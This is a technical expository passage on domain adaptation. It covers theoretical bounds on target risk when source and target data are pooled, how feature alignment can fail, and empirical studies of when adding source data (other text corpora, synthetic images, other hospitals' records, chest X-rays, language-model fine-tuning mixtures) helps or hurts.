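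Pooled cross-validation repeats the problem in the held-out data. In the spam example with 100 target and 10,000 source messages, each of ten folds holds about 10 target messages and 1,000 from other people. Under label shift, the expected validation errors are again the pooled risks, 0.20 for flagging on the word and 0.496 for never flagging, so validation favours the worse rule too. The first score has a standard error of only about 0.004, so it looks very reliable. Validation on the target messages alone has no such bias, but with 100 of them the standard error is 0.04. (Under covariate shift the learner can also reweight the held-out source examples, at a cost in variance.)

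### The term that the penalty leaves out

To get from mixture risk to target risk, Awasthi and colleagues add the largest value that the missing difference can take. Define the one-sided discrepancy as

dis(T, S) = max over h in H of [R_T(h) − R_S(h)].

It counts only the classifiers that do worse on the target, so it is never larger than the discrepancy with absolute values. Their upper bound, for a loss between 0 and 1 and weights that sum to one, is then

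R_T(h) ≤ R̂_α(h) + u·dis(T, S) + 2Rad_q(H) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n_eff)),

for every h in H at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. If all the weight is on the target sample, u = 0 and this is the standard bound for n examples. If source and target are identical, the discrepancy is zero and equal weights give the standard bound for n + m examples. In between, more source data at equal weights shrinks the last two terms, while u·dis(T, S) grows towards dis(T, S).

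Awasthi and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For any ε > 0 there is some h in H for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T(h) ≥ R̂_α(h) + u·dis(T, S) − 2Rad_q(H) − √(log(1/δ)/(2n_eff)) − ε.

The proof uses an h whose risk gap R_T(h) − R_S(h) is within ε of the maximum. For that h, the target risk is at least R_α(h) + u·dis(T, S) − ε, and the uniform-convergence argument replaces R_α(h) with the training loss. So no guarantee that omits the discrepancy term can hold for every h in H. The result doesn't prove that the gap is this large for the h a learner selects, because the h in the proof may have too high a training loss to be selected.

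Both cases occur in the running examples. The table leaves out sampling error.

| Classifier | Pooled risk | u × dis(T, S) | Sum | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs: "always +", which the learner picks | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Spam, label shift: "flag everything" | 0.504 | 0.396 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Spam, label shift: "flag on the word", which the learner picks | 0.20 | 0.396 | 0.596 | 0.20 |

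In the two-input example, the learner picks the classifier that attains the bound. In the spam example, "flag everything" attains it, but the learner picks a different classifier, for which the bound is about three times too high.

The discrepancy also has to be estimated. A learner with labels from both distributions can do this, but the estimate has to be accurate for all of H at once, so its error is of order √(d/n). This is the same dependence on the small target sample that the source data were supposed to remove. Awasthi and colleagues reduce the difficulty by taking the maximum only over classifiers close to the one trained on the target sample alone. They also show that the bound improves on target-only training if the true discrepancy and its value on the samples are both below √(log(1/δ)/(32n)) and the class is no harder to learn from the source sample than from the target one.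 With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.03, which sampling noise in 100 messages would often exceed by itself. These conditions aren't necessary for improvement, though, and the paper also gives an algorithm that chooses the weights by minimising a bound of this type.

### What accuracy on the mixture is worth

The discrepancy is a maximum over all of H, including classifiers that fit the pooled data poorly. Chen and Feng instead consider only predictors that do well on the mixture and calculate how badly such a predictor can do on the target.

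The analysis uses the hinge loss, which support vector machines minimise. The predictor gives each input a score g(x) between −1 and 1, and the sign of the score is the predicted label. With labels y coded as +1 and −1, the loss is 1 − y·g(x), so it is 0 for a fully confident right answer and 2 for a fully confident wrong one. Excess hinge risk is the predictor's expected hinge loss minus the lowest that any scoring function could achieve, and it is never smaller than the predictor's excess classification risk.

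At each location, the excess cost of a score is the absolute value of the local vote times the score's distance from the best score there. The same mistake therefore has one price under the target and another under the mixture. Their ratio depends on

Q(x) = v_α(x)/v_T(x),

the mixture vote as a multiple of the target vote. Where Q(x) = 0.1, a mistake adds ten times as much to the target excess as to the mixture excess. Where Q(x) is zero or negative, the votes have tied or the label has flipped, and a predictor can take the wrong side for the target at no cost in mixture excess.

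The conversion curve Ψ_α(t) is the largest target excess hinge risk of any predictor whose mixture excess is at most t. Chen and Feng find it by constructing the worst such predictor. This predictor first errs on the target at every flipped and tied location, where doing so adds no mixture excess. It then errs at the remaining locations in increasing order of Q until its mixture excess reaches t, because each unit of mixture excess adds 1/Q units of target excess. For every t, some predictor attains the curve, so no better guarantee is possible from the mixture excess alone.

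For example, suppose locations A, B and C from the previous section are each a region of width 0.1, with target votes of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the target's labels are evenly split everywhere else, predictions there don't affect the target excess. The largest possible target excess is then 2 × 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.08.

| Source weight u | Worst target excess at t = 0 | At t = 0.01 | At t = 0.02 |
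|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.052 |
| 0.3 | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.064 |
| 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.063 | 0.066 |

At u = 0.2 no label has flipped, so the curve starts at zero, but it rises five times as fast as t because the mixture only weakly favors one label at B. At u = 0.3 the label at B has flipped, and the curve starts at 0.02. More data can reduce t but can't change the starting value, which depends only on the two distributions and u.

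With continuous inputs, the curve can be infinitely steep at t = 0. This happens in the bell-curve example, where the mixture vote passes through zero at −0.91 while − is still clearly the likelier label in the target. Just below −0.91, Q is positive but arbitrarily small. The mixture's Bayes classifier has a target error 0.087 above the minimum, so Ψ_α(0) is twice that, about 0.17. Chen and Feng show that if the target weight of the locations with Q between 0 and ε is at most of the order ε^k, then Ψ_α(t) − Ψ_α(0) is at most of the order t^(k/(k+1)). They split the locations at a cutoff ε. Those above it contribute at most t/ε to the target excess, those below it contribute at most the order of ε^k, and the best cutoff balances the two. In the bell-curve example k = 1, which gives a square root, so halving this part of the bound requires cutting the mixture excess to a quarter.

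Their Example 1 has no flips. The inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 in both source and target, and the source and target samples each get half the weight. The target's label margin at x is x/4, so + has probability 62.5% at x = 1 and 50% at x = 0. The example considers two possible sources, one that favours the same labels as the target but much more strongly, and one that mildly favours the opposite label everywhere.

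| | Reinforcing source | Opposing source |
|---|---|---|
| Source margin at x | 3x/4 | −x/8 |
| Mixture margin at x | x/2 | x/16 |
| Q, the same at every x | 2 | ¼ |
| Target guarantee when mixture excess is 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.20 |
| Discrepancy, if H contains the Bayes classifier and its reverse | 0.125 | 0.094 |

Both mixtures have the target's Bayes classifier, which predicts + for positive x. Yet a mixture excess of 0.05 guarantees a target excess of at most 0.05/2 = 0.025 with the reinforcing source and at most 0.05/¼ = 0.20 with the opposing one. The target excess cannot exceed 0.25 anyway, so the second guarantee rules out little. Chen and Feng compare both with an illustrative target-only guarantee of 0.10, which the reinforcing source improves on and the opposing source does not. Ranking the sources by discrepancy would reverse this order, because the discrepancy is larger for the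 reinforcing source, whose clearer labels change the risks in a way that helps.

The budgets of 0.05 and 0.10 are illustrative, and the two mixtures are not equally easy to learn. The opposing mixture has very weak margins, so reaching an excess of 0.05 may take more data. For a weighted support vector machine, Chen and Feng bound the mixture excess that n and m examples allow, then evaluate the curve at that value to get the target guarantee. With the opposing source, Q = 1 − 3u/2, which reaches zero at u = ⅔. Naive pooling therefore gives only the trivial bound of 0.25 once m ≥ 2n, however small the mixture excess.

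The curve is exact, but computing it requires the votes, which the learner doesn't have. It also gives the worst case over all predictors with a given mixture excess, so a particular trained classifier may do better.

### The divergence bound and its hidden term

Other penalties are designed to reduce the difference between source and target directly, usually when the learner has many unlabelled target inputs. They are based on a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved for classifiers trained on the source. The bound splits the gap between source and target risk into a part that depends only on the inputs and a part that depends on the labels.

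For the inputs, take any two classifiers in H and compare how often they disagree on the source with how often they disagree on the target. Let D be the largest difference over all pairs (half of what the original paper calls the HΔH-divergence). For the labels, let h* be the classifier in H with the lowest sum of source and target risk, and let

λ = R_S(h*) + R_T(h*)

be that sum, the joint error. Then, for every h in H,

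R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + D + λ.

The proof compares h with h*. If h errs on a target example, then either h* errs there too or the two disagree, so R_T(h) is at most R_T(h*) plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate is within D of their disagreement rate on the source, which is at most R_S(h) + R_S(h*) because they can disagree only where at least one of them errs. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. For a learner that trains on both samples, Ben-David and colleagues similarly show that the mixture risk and the target risk of any h in H differ by at most u(D + λ).

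The divergence D can be estimated without labels, given enough inputs and a class of finite VC dimension. Ben-David and colleagues relate it to telling source inputs from target inputs. If a classifier can't separate them, D is small. Awasthi and colleagues point out that λ, by contrast, can't be estimated from the data available in the unlabelled setting, and Redko and colleagues write that terms of this kind usually require at least some target labels. About two-thirds of the learning bounds in their survey's summary table contain such a term.

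The two-input example shows that either D or λ can be large, depending on H. When H contains only "always +" and "always −", the two classifiers disagree on every input in both distributions, so D = 0 and H cannot be used to detect any difference between the inputs. But λ = 0.8, because "always +" has the lowest sum of risks, 0.1 + 0.7. When H contains all four classifiers, one of them is right everywhere, so λ = 0, but D rises to 0.6, the difference in how often a occurs in the two distributions. The learner could detect the problem from unlabelled data in the second case, but not in the first.

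The bound is also loose. If source and target are identical, then D = 0 and λ is twice the lowest risk in H, so the bound for the best classifier is three times its actual risk. Awasthi and colleagues make this criticism and attribute it to Mansour and colleagues, whose alternative bound from 2009 avoids the factor of three. However, that bound compares the best source classifier with the best target classifier, which also requires target labels.

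### How aligned features can fail

Feature alignment uses the bound to design a training objective. A neural network maps each input x to features z = g(x), and a classifier works on z. Training minimises the source error plus a penalty for differences between the source and target features. A well-known example is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN; Ganin et al., 2016), which trains a second network to tell source features from target features while the feature map is trained to prevent this. If training succeeds, R_S and D are both small, but λ also depends on the features, and training can increase it undetected.

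*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a worst-case example of this failure. The source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. The target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 3/2 makes no errors on either, so λ = 0 for the original inputs. Now let g add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then uniform between 0 and 1, so no penalty can distinguish them. However, label 1 now lies above ½ in the source and below ½ in the target. Any prediction at a given z is therefore wrong for exactly one of the two, so R_S + R_T = 1 for every classifier, and a classifier with perfect source accuracy has a target error of 100%.

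A different map would have worked. If g sends each target input x to 2 − x instead of x − 1, the target features are still uniform between 0 and 1, but now the features with label 1 lie above ½ in both distributions. Both maps have zero source error and zero penalty, and the source labels and unlabelled target inputs give no basis for choosing between them.

In this example, half of all labels are 1 in both distributions. When the class rates differ, exact alignment causes errors even without such a reversal. Suppose 90% of source labels and 50% of target labels are 1, and the features are perfectly aligned. Any classifier then predicts 1 for the same fraction p of inputs in both distributions. Its source error is at least |p − 0.9| and its target error is at least |p − 0.5|, so the two sum to at least 0.4. A classifier with a source error of 0.05 therefore has a target error of at least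 0.35.

Zhao and colleagues prove a version that also covers imperfect alignment. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Write J_Y for the distance between the class rates and J_Z for the distance between the features. If J_Y is at least J_Z, then

R_S + R_T ≥ ½(J_Y − J_Z)².

For perfectly aligned features and class rates of 90% and 50%, this bound is only 0.07, much weaker than the direct argument. It still shows the same conflict, since making J_Z smaller raises the lower bound on the total error. In the interval example, the bound is zero because the class rates are equal, but the actual total error is 1. *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021) gives a lower bound based on how far the source and target labelling rules disagree in feature space, which yields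 the correct target error of 1 for this example.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on three collections of handwritten or photographed digits whose class rates differ. In all four pairings they plotted, target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations, then declined slowly while source accuracy kept improving. They saw a similar pattern on datasets they had artificially unbalanced. This fits the lower bound, although the decline could have other causes. Someone who watched only the source accuracy and the alignment penalty would have trained for too long.

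Alignment can also do harm under covariate shift, where source labels are correct for the target. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that requiring the features to match is too strict when source and target partly overlap, and gives examples in which plain training on the source does better. In the two-input example, input a is more common in the source, so any features that distinguish a from b will have different distributions in the two domains. Satisfying the penalty completely requires merging a and b, and the best classifier for the source is then "always +", which has a target error of 0.7. Without the penalty, a learner trained only on source data would find the classifier that is right on both inputs.

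### Class weights and target labels

One way to handle different class rates is to reweight the source classes before comparing features. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls algorithms that learn invariant features and minimise source error "fundamentally flawed" when the class rates differ. It replaces exact alignment with generalised label shift, the assumption that features within each class have the same distribution in source and target. Under this assumption, applying the importance weights for label shift to the source examples should make their feature distribution match the target's, so the lower bound is no longer an obstacle. In the example with 90% positives in the source and 50% in the target, the weights are 0.56 for positives and 5 for negatives.

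Recent work extends this approach to larger class differences between source and target. *Partial Domain Adaptation via Importance Sampling-based Shift Correction* (2025) resamples the source data to form a new training distribution and bounds the gap between the error on that distribution and the target error. One term in the bound grows with the difference in class rates, which the resampling reduces. Another reflects differences between the distributions within each class. *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026) extends the earlier bounds for generalised label shift to cases where some classes occur in only one of the two distributions.

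Class weights don't fix the interval example because its class rates are equal, so every weight is 1 and the weighted penalty is still zero for the harmful map. The assumption about features within classes fails in this example, and it can't be tested with unlabelled data.

The other reply is to measure the difference in labels. Zhao and colleagues give a bound without λ, whose last term is the average difference between the source and target labelling rules, over either the source or the target inputs, whichever average is smaller. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that this term has no definite value when some inputs occur in only one distribution. In the interval example, the source has no inputs between 1 and 2, so its data don't determine how the source rule would label inputs there. Extending the rule "1 above −½" gives an average difference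 of ½ on the target, but other extensions can give any value from 0 to 1.

Chen and Xia avoid the problem by comparing labels only between paired source and target inputs, so they never need a source label where there are no source inputs. They form the pairs with entropic optimal transport, which looks for a way to move one distribution onto the other over a short total distance while keeping the pairing somewhat spread out. Their bound on the target risk adds two terms to the source risk, one for how far the inputs move and one for the average difference between the label distributions of paired inputs. Both terms can be estimated when the source and target samples are labelled. The paper tests the method on enzyme data and two image benchmarks. The bound requires the loss and the classifier's output to change at a limited rate as their inputs change, which excludes a classifier that jumps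 from one label to the other and is scored by 0–1 loss.

A few target labels can reveal a bad alignment. In the interval example, a classifier with perfect source accuracy gets every target example wrong under the translated features and every one right under the mirrored features, so one held-out labelled target example is enough to choose between them. Real cases usually show smaller differences and need more labels. With 100 held-out target labels and an error rate near 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish two feature maps whose target risks differ by a point or two.

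## Does adding source data hurt in practice?

Adding source data sometimes increases error on the target, but it also reduces error on many tasks where source and target clearly differ. Researchers have tested this on text, hospital records and images by training one classifier on the target sample alone and another on the pooled data, then comparing their errors on new target data. We can't estimate from these results how often pooling hurts, because nobody chose the tasks at random. Some researchers set out to demonstrate harm, and others chose tasks on which a new method had room to improve.

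### Twenty language tasks

One of the broader early comparisons comes from Daumé (2009), in *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, a paper first presented in 2007. In each of its twenty tasks, a classifier labels every word of a text, for example with its part of speech or with whether it belongs to a name. The target training sets contain between about 11,000 and 364,000 words. The source is either one large collection or all the other collections in the same group. Daumé trained an averaged perceptron, which is a linear classifier, on the source only, the target only, the union, and a weighted union in which every source example gets the same weight, chosen by cross-validation. Six of the tasks show the range of error rates, in per cent:

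| Task | n | m | Source only | Target only | Union | Weighted union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, PubMed abstracts | 11,264 | 950,028 | 12.02 | 4.15 | 5.43 | 4.15 |
| Phrases, Switchboard conversations | 45,282 | 555,413 | 15.90 | 4.15 | 4.50 | 4.10 |
| Names, newswire | 44,364 | 201,714 | 4.78 | 3.71 | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Names, telephone speech | 39,677 | 206,401 | 2.08 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
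| Names, CoNLL news text | 29,791 | 256,145 | 2.49 | 2.95 | 1.80 | 1.75 |
| Phrases, one section of the Brown corpus | 11,696 | 588,999 | 3.57 | 6.59 | 3.14 | 3.11 |

Naive pooling had a lower error than target-only training on 16 of the 20 tasks and a higher error on four. Two of the four losses are tiny. Pooling misclassified about one more word on Usenet posts (0.02 percentage points over 4,387 test words) and about eight more on newswire. The losses on PubMed and Switchboard are clear, at roughly 190 and 150 words. The weighted union beat target-only training on 19 tasks and tied with it on PubMed, probably because cross-validation gave the source almost no weight there.

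How well the source does alone partly predicts whether pooling helps. On all nine tasks where source-only training beat target-only training, pooling cut the target-only error by about 1 to 3.5 points. Pooling hurt on four of the ten tasks where target-only training did better. But it still helped a little for names in telephone speech, where the source-only error is more than four times the target-only error.

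Daumé's own method gives some evidence about why adding source data hurt. It makes three copies of every feature: one shared by both samples, one for the source and one for the target. The classifier can then treat "monitor" as a likely verb in the *Wall Street Journal* and a likely noun in reviews of computer hardware, whereas the plain classifier must use the same weights for both. With the same data, this method lowered the error to 3.61% on PubMed and 3.51% on Switchboard, below target-only training in both cases. Much of the harm on these two tasks therefore came from the plain classifier's limited capacity, which forced source and target to share every weight. The experiment can't show whether posterior drift or covariate shift was responsible, because either can raise the error of a restricted class of classifiers.

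The extra weights can also make results worse. On each of the eight separate sections of the Brown corpus, where source-only training already beat target-only training, the plain union beat Daumé's method. Similarly, *CrossTrainer* (2019) reports that five adaptation methods did worse than training on the union in a product-review task with 500 target examples.

### A little can help where a lot hurts

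Each of Daumé's tasks has one fixed source size. In *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) instead fixed n and increased m. They found that target error can fall at first and then rise above its starting value.

Their simplest example has two classes, each with a bell curve of standard deviation σ on a line. The source looks the same but lies a distance Δ to the right. A learner who doesn't know which examples are which puts the threshold halfway between the two class averages of the pooled sample. With balanced classes, the expected squared error of that threshold is

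(uΔ)² + σ²/(n + m).

The first term is the squared bias, which grows with the source's share. The second is the variance, which shrinks as the sample grows. For n = 100, σ = 10 and Δ = 1.5:

| Source examples m | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 29 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 80 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.86 | 0.09 | 1.95 |

The total is lowest near m = 29. Pooling becomes worse than target-only training once the source share u exceeds σ²/(nΔ²), which is 0.44 here. If Δ is at most σ/√n, or 1 in this example, pooling is no worse than target-only training, however much source data is added. More target data lowers the tolerable source share because the target sample alone then gives a more precise threshold. The choice of m has little effect on accuracy in this example. With class averages at −5 and 5, even the best threshold misclassifies 31%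 of target cases, and the error rates in the best and worst rows of the table differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

De Silva and colleagues also found that a neural network's error can fall and then rise as source data is added. In one experiment, the target task was to tell birds from cats in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and the source data were the same kind of images rotated by a fixed angle. Adding slightly rotated images lowered the error steadily. At 60 and 135 degrees, the error was higher with 20 source images per target image than with fewer. With images of frogs and horses, adding lightly blurred images lowered the error throughout, while adding heavily blurred ones lowered it and then raised it. In another experiment, the task was to classify photographs of dogs, elephants and horses using ten target photographs per class. Adding sketches of the same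 animals lowered the error at first and then raised it.

Rotating an image of a cat doesn't change its label, so different labelling is unlikely to have caused the harm in the rotation experiment. A network with enough capacity and data could learn both orientations. The harm probably comes from limited capacity, too few target images, or the way the networks train. De Silva and colleagues note one problem with training: when m is much larger than n, a random batch contains very few target images. In their experiments with a weighted loss, filling half or three quarters of each batch with target images lowered the error.

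Adding source data doesn't always end up raising the error. When the target was CIFAR-10 and the source was ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes, more source data kept lowering the error, though more slowly than more CIFAR-10 images did. With many target examples, the initial dip shrank or disappeared, and for some source-target pairs the error rose from the start.

### Synthetic images as a source

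Synthetic images are useful for testing this because experimenters can make as much source data as they need. *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026) tests thirty ratios of real to synthetic plant images. The average counting error was 1.069 branches with real images only and 0.988 with seven synthetic images per real one. Above about 22 synthetic images per real one, the error was higher than with real images only. The best source share u was therefore 0.875, and adding source data began to hurt at about 0.96, so a high u is not necessarily a mistake.

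How much source data can be added before it hurts depends on its quality. In *Beyond Real Data*, Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025) trained a network to outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, using 100 real scans and between a quarter and eight times as much synthetic data. As they added synthetic data, the validation loss fell and then rose, and the best ratio of synthetic to real data was about two to one. They then degraded the synthetic images by controlled amounts, stopping the image generator before it had removed all the noise. With noisier images, the loss rose more sharply and the best ratio was lower. In another experiment with 500 real CIFAR-10 images, adding more data from their best generator kept improving accuracy, while data from poorer generators improved it less or reduced it.

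These results probably make pooling look better than it is. Shidani and colleagues trained the generator on other real scans from the target distribution, so its output carried information that the 100 training scans lacked. A naturally collected source isn't derived from target data in this way.

Replacing target data is a different experiment from adding source data. *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025) keeps the training set at 2,240 images and varies the synthetic share. Accuracy barely changed with up to 25% synthetic images and stayed above 99% at 75%, but dropped markedly at 100%. At 75%, the remaining 560 real images were apparently almost enough for this easy task. The result shows that synthetic images could save labelling effort, but it doesn't show that adding them to 2,240 real images would have lowered the error. The best amount of synthetic data also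 varies with the task. In *Breast Ultrasound Tumor Generation via Mask Generator and Text-Guided Network* (2025), one classifier did best with 25% as much synthetic data as real data, while models that outlined tumours did best on the same dataset at 200%.

### Choosing which hospital to add

Hospitals often have several possible sources of data and little idea which will help. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied this problem with records from twelve US hospitals, using 1,500 intensive-care stays from each for training and 400 for testing. They trained logistic regression, boosted decision trees (LightGBM) and a recurrent neural network (LSTM) to predict death, and averaged the results over repeated splits of the data. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died gets a higher risk score than one who survived. An AUC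 of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

With logistic regression, adding the records of hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. The 0.01 drop is hard to distinguish from noise because, at typical death rates of 5% to 10%, a test set of 400 contains only 20 to 40 deaths. Adding three hospitals produced larger losses. The AUC at hospital 199 was 0.842 with its own data alone, 0.855 with the three hospitals closest to it, 0.842 with a mixture of hospitals of the same total size, and 0.826 with the three furthest.

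"Closest" here means hardest to tell apart. For each pair of hospitals, Shen and colleagues trained a logistic classifier to predict which one a record came from, then averaged its estimated probability of "source" over the source records. The average is near ½ if the hospitals look alike and near 1 if the classifier separates them easily. A related measure averages the logarithm of the odds s/(1 − s) over the source records, where s is the classifier's estimate. Because these odds approximate the ratio of source to target density, this average estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

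The average score had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUC when a model trained at one hospital moved to another. That change had a correlation of 0.47 with the effect of adding the hospital's data. Distances based on age, sex, race and death rates showed no significant correlation. A correlation of −0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation, so the score is useful for shortlisting sources but not for predicting whether a given one will help. Shen and colleagues tested the shortlist on two target hospitals. The shortlist also mattered less for the LSTM, which improved slightly at hospital 443 even when data from the three furthest hospitals was added.

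Including the death label in the score made almost no difference. This is unsurprising because a logistic classifier without interaction terms can detect that one hospital has more deaths, but not that a symptom predicts death in one hospital and not in another. The score therefore mainly measures differences in the inputs, and it could rank a source as close even if its labels conflict badly with the target's.

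Measuring performance by AUC also hides part of the problem. Hospital 73, one of the three furthest for both target hospitals, had a death rate of 1.9%. Pooling with such a source can put the decision threshold in the wrong place, as in the bell-curve example for label shift, but AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. In *ARMD-Predict*, a study of antibiotic resistance, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) resampled data from unseen hospitals to a resistance rate of 40%. The median gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.20. Adjusting for the new rate reduced the gap to 0.06 without changing the AUC.

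### Shortcuts that pooling creates

Pooling can also create a pattern that neither sample contains. Suppose hospital A has many pneumonia patients, hospital B has few, and their X-ray machines leave different marks on the image. The marks are unrelated to pneumonia within each hospital, but they predict it in the pooled data because an image from A is more likely to show a patient with pneumonia. A network can then use the hospital as a shortcut for the diagnosis.

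Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested whether adding data from a second hospital hurts, using four public chest X-ray collections with 100,000 to 243,000 images each. They trained a DenseNet-121, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, on nine yes-or-no labels. For each label they compared training on one hospital with training on that hospital plus another, giving 108 comparisons. They scored each model by its lowest accuracy among four groups, the sick and the healthy patients at each of the two hospitals.

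Adding the second hospital lowered this score in 47 of the 108 comparisons, even though the test included patients from the added hospital. When Compton and colleagues cut the pooled data to the size of the original sample, the share of comparisons with a lower score rose from 43% to 51%, so part of the benefit of pooling came from having more images. For most diseases, the harm was greater when the disease was rarer in the added hospital than in the original one.

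Two findings support the shortcut explanation. First, the hospital is very easy to recognise. A network could tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels at the centre of the image. Second, in 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy changed as expected, rising for patients whom the shortcut would label correctly and falling for those whom it would label wrongly. A change in the overall class rate alone would produce a different pattern. If the network just became more reluctant to diagnose the disease, it would do better on healthy patients and worse on sick ones at both hospitals.

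Removing the difference in disease rates usually reduced the harm from pooling but did not always eliminate it. Compton and colleagues discarded images until the disease was equally common in both hospitals. This raised the score in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had hurt, but only 33 of those then scored higher than training on a single hospital. In the 61 cases where pooling had not hurt, balancing lowered the score in 26, probably because it discarded data. With the sample size held fixed, balanced pooling scored lower than training on a single hospital in 16% of tasks.

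Poor worst-group accuracy doesn't show that target error has risen. Suppose 20% of patients at hospital A and 2% at hospital B have a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray is ten times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one. The odds of disease given the shadow are 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 at A and about 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 at B. To minimise total errors, a classifier that recognises the hospital should diagnose the disease from this shadow at A but not at B. It will then miss every sick patient at B whose only sign is the shadow, so worst-group accuracy is poor even though overall error is as low as possible.

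If the image always reveals the hospital, source and target share no inputs. The mixture's Bayes classifier is then also optimal for each hospital, so source labels don't change the best prediction for any target image. A shortcut can still raise target error if the network relies on it instead of learning harder signs of disease, but worst-group accuracy over two hospitals can't establish this. Compton and colleagues' finding is compatible with a 2018 result they cite from Zech and colleagues, in which pooling two sites raised average accuracy and AUC on a combined test set.

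Differences in labelling are another possible cause in the X-ray study. Compton and colleagues note that the four collections derived their labels in different ways, so the same image might count as pneumonia in one and not in another. Their experiment doesn't measure how often that happens.

### Does pretraining remove the problem?

Pretraining, which gives a network useful features before it sees either sample, reduced the error in the image experiments but did not remove the harm from a poor source. The X-ray networks were already pretrained. De Silva and colleagues also tested pretraining directly. They pretrained a network on 14,000 ImageNet pictures of birds and cats, then fine-tuned it on 100 target pictures of the same two classes mixed with source pictures of ships and trucks. The pretrained network made fewer errors at every source size, but its error still rose as they added more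 source pictures. Data augmentation (random crops and flips) gave the same result, as did tuning the training settings on a validation set of only target images.

That test is harsh, because no one would choose data on ships and trucks to help with birds and cats. Language models are usually fine-tuned on more closely related data, and adding general data often helps. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on equal amounts of general instructions, mathematics and code, with 660,000 tokens (word pieces) of each. Tripling the general instructions while keeping the other two fixed also improved the model's predictions of mathematics and code. They suggest this is because mathematics and coding problems come in the form of instructions. The experiment stopped at three times the original amount, so it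 provides little evidence about whether a much larger amount would hurt.

*From Amateur to Master* (2025) covers a wider range of proportions. It trains a language model on synthetic text from the target subjects together with general "replay" data meant to preserve the model's existing knowledge.

| Target-subject data : general data | Score on target subjects |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0.411 |
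| 1 : 3 | 0.426 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.441 |
| 3 : 1 | 0.428 |
| 9 : 1 | 0.414 |

The best mixture is half general data, even for someone who cares only about the target subjects. The rise and fall resembles the image results, but the mechanism may differ, because general data can help here by preventing the model from forgetting skills it needs for the target. That benefit doesn't arise for a classifier trained from scratch.

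The order of training matters too. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that mixing a small fraction of domain text into general pretraining and then fine-tuning on the domain gives better domain performance than using the domain text only for fine-tuning. The source share is close to 1 during pretraining, but the final stage trains on the target data.

Conflicting examples can still do harm. *When Inverse Data Outperforms* (2025) compares fine-tuning on forward reasoning problems, on reversed ones, and on both. The mixed model separated good answers from irrelevant ones only narrowly, and gave good answers a lower probability than the models trained on one kind of problem did. The paper attributes this to inconsistent supervision, which would be a form of different labelling, but it doesn't isolate that cause.

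The older finding that source data can hurt carries over to pretrained networks, but the amount at which harm begins doesn't. The language-model experiments vary proportions or modest quantities, whereas a direct counterpart to De Silva and colleagues' experiments would hold a small target sample fixed and add general data until the target score fell below that of target-only training.

### Where pooling wins

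*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger hospital comparison in which pooling did little harm. The researchers used 122,251 intensive-care stays from health systems in Chicago (UCMC and Northwestern) and Boston, with 70% of each system's stays used for training. The models predicted twelve outcomes, including death, low blood pressure and the need for a ventilator. The table gives the average AUC with local training data and then with all three training sets.

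| Model | UCMC, n ≈ 15,400 | Northwestern, n ≈ 46,000 | Boston, n ≈ 24,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.746 → 0.756 | 0.779 → 0.790 | 0.768 → 0.781 |
| LightGBM | 0.787 → 0.784 | 0.793 → 0.804 | 0.800 → 0.797 |
| Transformer, one pass | 0.770 → 0.790 | 0.794 → 0.802 | 0.798 → 0.808 |
| Transformer, five passes | 0.801 → 0.805 | 0.809 → 0.818 | 0.821 → 0.824 |

Pooling raised the average in ten of the twelve comparisons and lowered it by 0.003 in the other two. Most of the changes are smaller than the uncertainty of about 0.01 to 0.02 on each figure, so the safest reading is that pooling gave a small benefit and no visible harm. For the transformers, Burkhart and colleagues describe fitting the final outcome classifiers on each dataset's own training records, so pooling may have affected only the features. That is a less demanding test than pooling the labels as well.

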